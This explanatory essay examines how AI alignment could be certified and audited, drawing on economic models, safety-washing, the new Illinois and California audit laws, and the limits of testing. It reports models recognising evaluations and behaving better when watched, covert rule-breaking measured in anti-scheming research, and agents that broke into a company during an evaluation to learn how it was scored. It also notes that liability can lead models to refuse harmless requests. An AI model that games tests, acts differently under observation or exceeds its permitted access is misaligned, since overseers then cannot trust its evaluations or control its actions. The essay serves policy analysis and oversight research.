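If the reliable model costs 3 million dollars a month to build, both developers will sell the ordinary one unless more than nine in ten users understand the certificate. If a quarter of users understand it, society forgoes a gain of 1.5 million dollars a month. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap and attribute it to users who cannot interpret the certificate. Based on the last row of the table, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Even if everyone understood the certificate, a building cost of 4 or 5 million dollars a month would deter both developers, because price competition passes much of the benefit on to users.

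A regulator could instead ban the ordinary model. In the example, every user would gain 9 dollars and each of the two developers would pay 3 million, for a net benefit of 3 million dollars a month. But if building cost each developer 5 million, the ban would do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour such bans where mistakes are costly for nearly every user, as in medicine, but not for casual drafting.

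Making developers liable for the harm their models cause works even if no users understand the certificate. If a quarter of users understood it, one developer would build the reliable model once it expected doing so to avoid about $8 in damages per user per month. According to the paper, heavy liability can also keep new firms out and lead developers to make their models refuse harmless requests.

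The model counts only benefits to users, but a misaligned AI could also harm people who never bought it. Buyers would then have even less reason to pay for the better AI, which would deepen the trap. The model also assumes that the certificate is true. Ensuring this is the harder problem for alignment, because even users who understand a certificate perfectly gain nothing from it if the certifier could not establish the facts.

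### Safety-washing

Critics of AI companies have adapted the word greenwashing into safety-washing, which means misleading people into thinking that an AI product is safe or that its maker makes safety a high priority. For example, a company might present its safety team to journalists but give the team no power to delay a release. It might also advertise that its chatbot avoids offensive remarks and call this AI safety, although people worried about losing control of AI mean something else by the term.

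The second example shows why the accusation is hard to prove. A researcher may sincerely believe that the harms of present systems matter more than a future loss of control, and reducing those harms does make AI safer. People can measure a factory's carbon emissions, whereas experts disagree about which methods would make advanced AI safe. A charge of safety-washing may therefore reflect only a disagreement about method. Food differs only in degree, since experts also disagree about what counts as humane farming. Specific claims would help in both cases. "Safe AI" is as vague as "eco-friendly", but others can check a claim such as "Our model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack".

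Some people concerned about AI have looked to fair trade for guidance. In a history of that movement, Harris recommends keeping the number of competing schemes small, preparing to resist companies that want weaker rules, and expecting flexible criteria to loosen first. For AI, these lessons suggest limiting developers' influence over the rules that bind them, but excluding developers altogether would probably backfire, because they know the most about their own systems. The history of one movement is weak evidence about a very different industry.

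Developers already take part in writing the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that requires the largest developers, including them, to be audited, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, a state agency, Republican senators and a non-profit that wanted strict rules. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor and protected company secrets, so it is unclear from them whether the developers weakened the law or made it more workable.

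Users may not distinguish well between an outside check and a company's own claim. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in the UK to each rate their approval of one kind of certifier, on a scale from 1 to 7, for AI uses such as reading medical scans, allocating social housing and setting insurance prices. Governments averaged 4.8, non-profit groups 4.5, and both commercial certifiers and companies that certify themselves 4.2. Only governments' lead over the last two was statistically significant, and it appeared for health and public safety but not for housing, pensions or finance.

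Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference between a commercial certifier and a self-declaration. Alternatively, participants may have understood it but trusted a paid certifier no more than the company that pays it. The study cannot show which explanation is correct, and it measured approval, not what people would buy. It also concerned qualities such as fairness and transparency, so it is only indirect evidence about certificates for alignment.

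### Inspecting a field and testing a model

An organic inspector can check the field and shed and compare the receipts with the harvest. She knows from the rules what to look for, and if she finds a banned pesticide, everyone agrees on what it means. By contrast, no accepted test establishes that an AI model is aligned. A tester can show that a model behaved well in certain situations, but can only infer whether it would behave well in others.

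Inferring how a model behaves in use from how it behaves in tests is risky if the model can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Much more capable models released since then may be better at this.

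There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, special training reduced the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent. But models behaved better when they described the situation as a test in their written reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests more often.

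A model can also act on the test itself, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored the agents. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model is passive, as a laboratory can with a milk sample, though the incident does not measure how often models recognise tests.

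Producers of ordinary goods also prepare for inspections, as the logging companies in Cameroon did. Official logging records later exposed the companies, and AI developers could likewise examine records of how a model behaves in real use. Illinois's law counts a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

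### Identical copies and cheap tests

In other respects, AI models are easier to check than farms. An inspector who approves one field learns little about the next, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so testing one copy provides evidence about the others. Testers can also repeat a test thousands of times at low cost and change one detail at a time to see what alters the result.

If a tester runs 30,000 conversations that are a random sample of real use and finds no misconduct, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000. This is far more precise than a yearly farm visit allows, but a model with 10 million conversations a day could still misbehave in up to 1,000 of them. The bound also assumes that the model cannot distinguish tests from real use. If it can identify nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 tests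 count, and the rate in real use could be as high as 1 in 1,000. If it can identify all of them, the tests provide no evidence about real use.

An alignment test result applies only to the version of the model that the tester examined. Developers update their models, and customers can train them further on their own data or connect them to new tools. A certificate would therefore need something like a chain of custody to show that a buyer is using the certified version. This is easier for software than for coffee, because a computer can confirm that two copies of a model's weights are identical. But a model with the same weights may still behave differently if a customer gives it access to a bank account.

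Another advantage is that only a few companies build the most advanced models, while FSC's certifiers deal with tens of thousands of certificate holders. An auditor could spend months at each developer, or stay there permanently. But an auditor with so few clients can hardly afford to lose one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

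### Who chooses, pays and licenses AI auditors

Illinois was the first American state to require yearly outside audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The law begins to apply in January 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. The audits cover companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

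The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The fee may not depend on the findings, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish the report with sensitive passages removed.

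Under these rules, a developer cannot pay for a favourable result, but it can hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Illinois allows developers to choose and pay their auditors, and in the behavioural experiment on social audits, auditors were lenient when the supplier did both.

The audit checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, follows it and makes the required disclosures. It does not certify alignment either, since an auditor could find that the developer followed every rule even if the model were misaligned. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, such as how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the developer sets the thresholds and so acts partly as its own standard owner.

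Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6 percent of yearly revenue. A published report of a violation may cost a developer more than the fine if customers read it.

It is also unclear who is qualified to carry out the audits. The industry group TechNet objected that, without national standards, auditors would make highly subjective judgements. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist.

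California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate who may audit AI but do not require developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must be on a public register, which the state must open in 2027. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer within the past year. The second law offers a voluntary state credential to organisations that prove their expertise.

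A developer's main incentive to seek an audit is legal. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit done under the credential law, though the audit does not settle the case. A certificate therefore has value even if buyers ignore it, but developers also have a reason to choose the credentialed auditor who is easiest to satisfy.

On 18 November, experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended going much further. They proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters adds that they want the state to license auditors, have the power to revoke those licences, and consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. The table compares these arrangements with FSC's.

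| Arrangement | Is an audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who licenses the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Only to get the label | Forest manager | Forest manager | FSC's accreditation body |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Yes, for the largest developers | Developer | Developer | Nobody, but the auditor must show competence |
| California's 2026 laws | No | Developer | Developer | The state keeps a register and offers a voluntary credential |
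| California experts' proposals | Yes | Possibly state officials | Developer | The state |

If the state assigned auditors, developers could no longer shop for a certifier, and they could not escape the arrangement by giving up a label, as forest managers can. State assignment would therefore come closest to the Gujarat reform, which made auditors far more honest. But in Gujarat, engineers could repeat a pollution reading and show that the auditor's figure was wrong. An AI auditor who overlooks misalignment may have made no detectable error, so paying auditors for accuracy would work only for the parts of an audit that others can repeat. The proposals also need legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December.

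Insurers are another possible check, because they lose their own money if they misjudge a risk. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance could make safety-washing less attractive, since a company that understated its risks would still face an insurer's assessment. The paper acknowledges that insurers have trouble assessing opaque systems and that many firms rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from many firms at once. Insurers also set prices from past losses, which are little help in pricing a kind of failure that has not happened yet.

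At the federal level, AI executives have signed only a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that they met President Trump in late September and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

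Anthropic also committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators based permanently at the developer could see far more than yearly visitors, including how a model behaves before its release. But as long as their access depends on a voluntary promise, a developer that dislikes their findings can end it.
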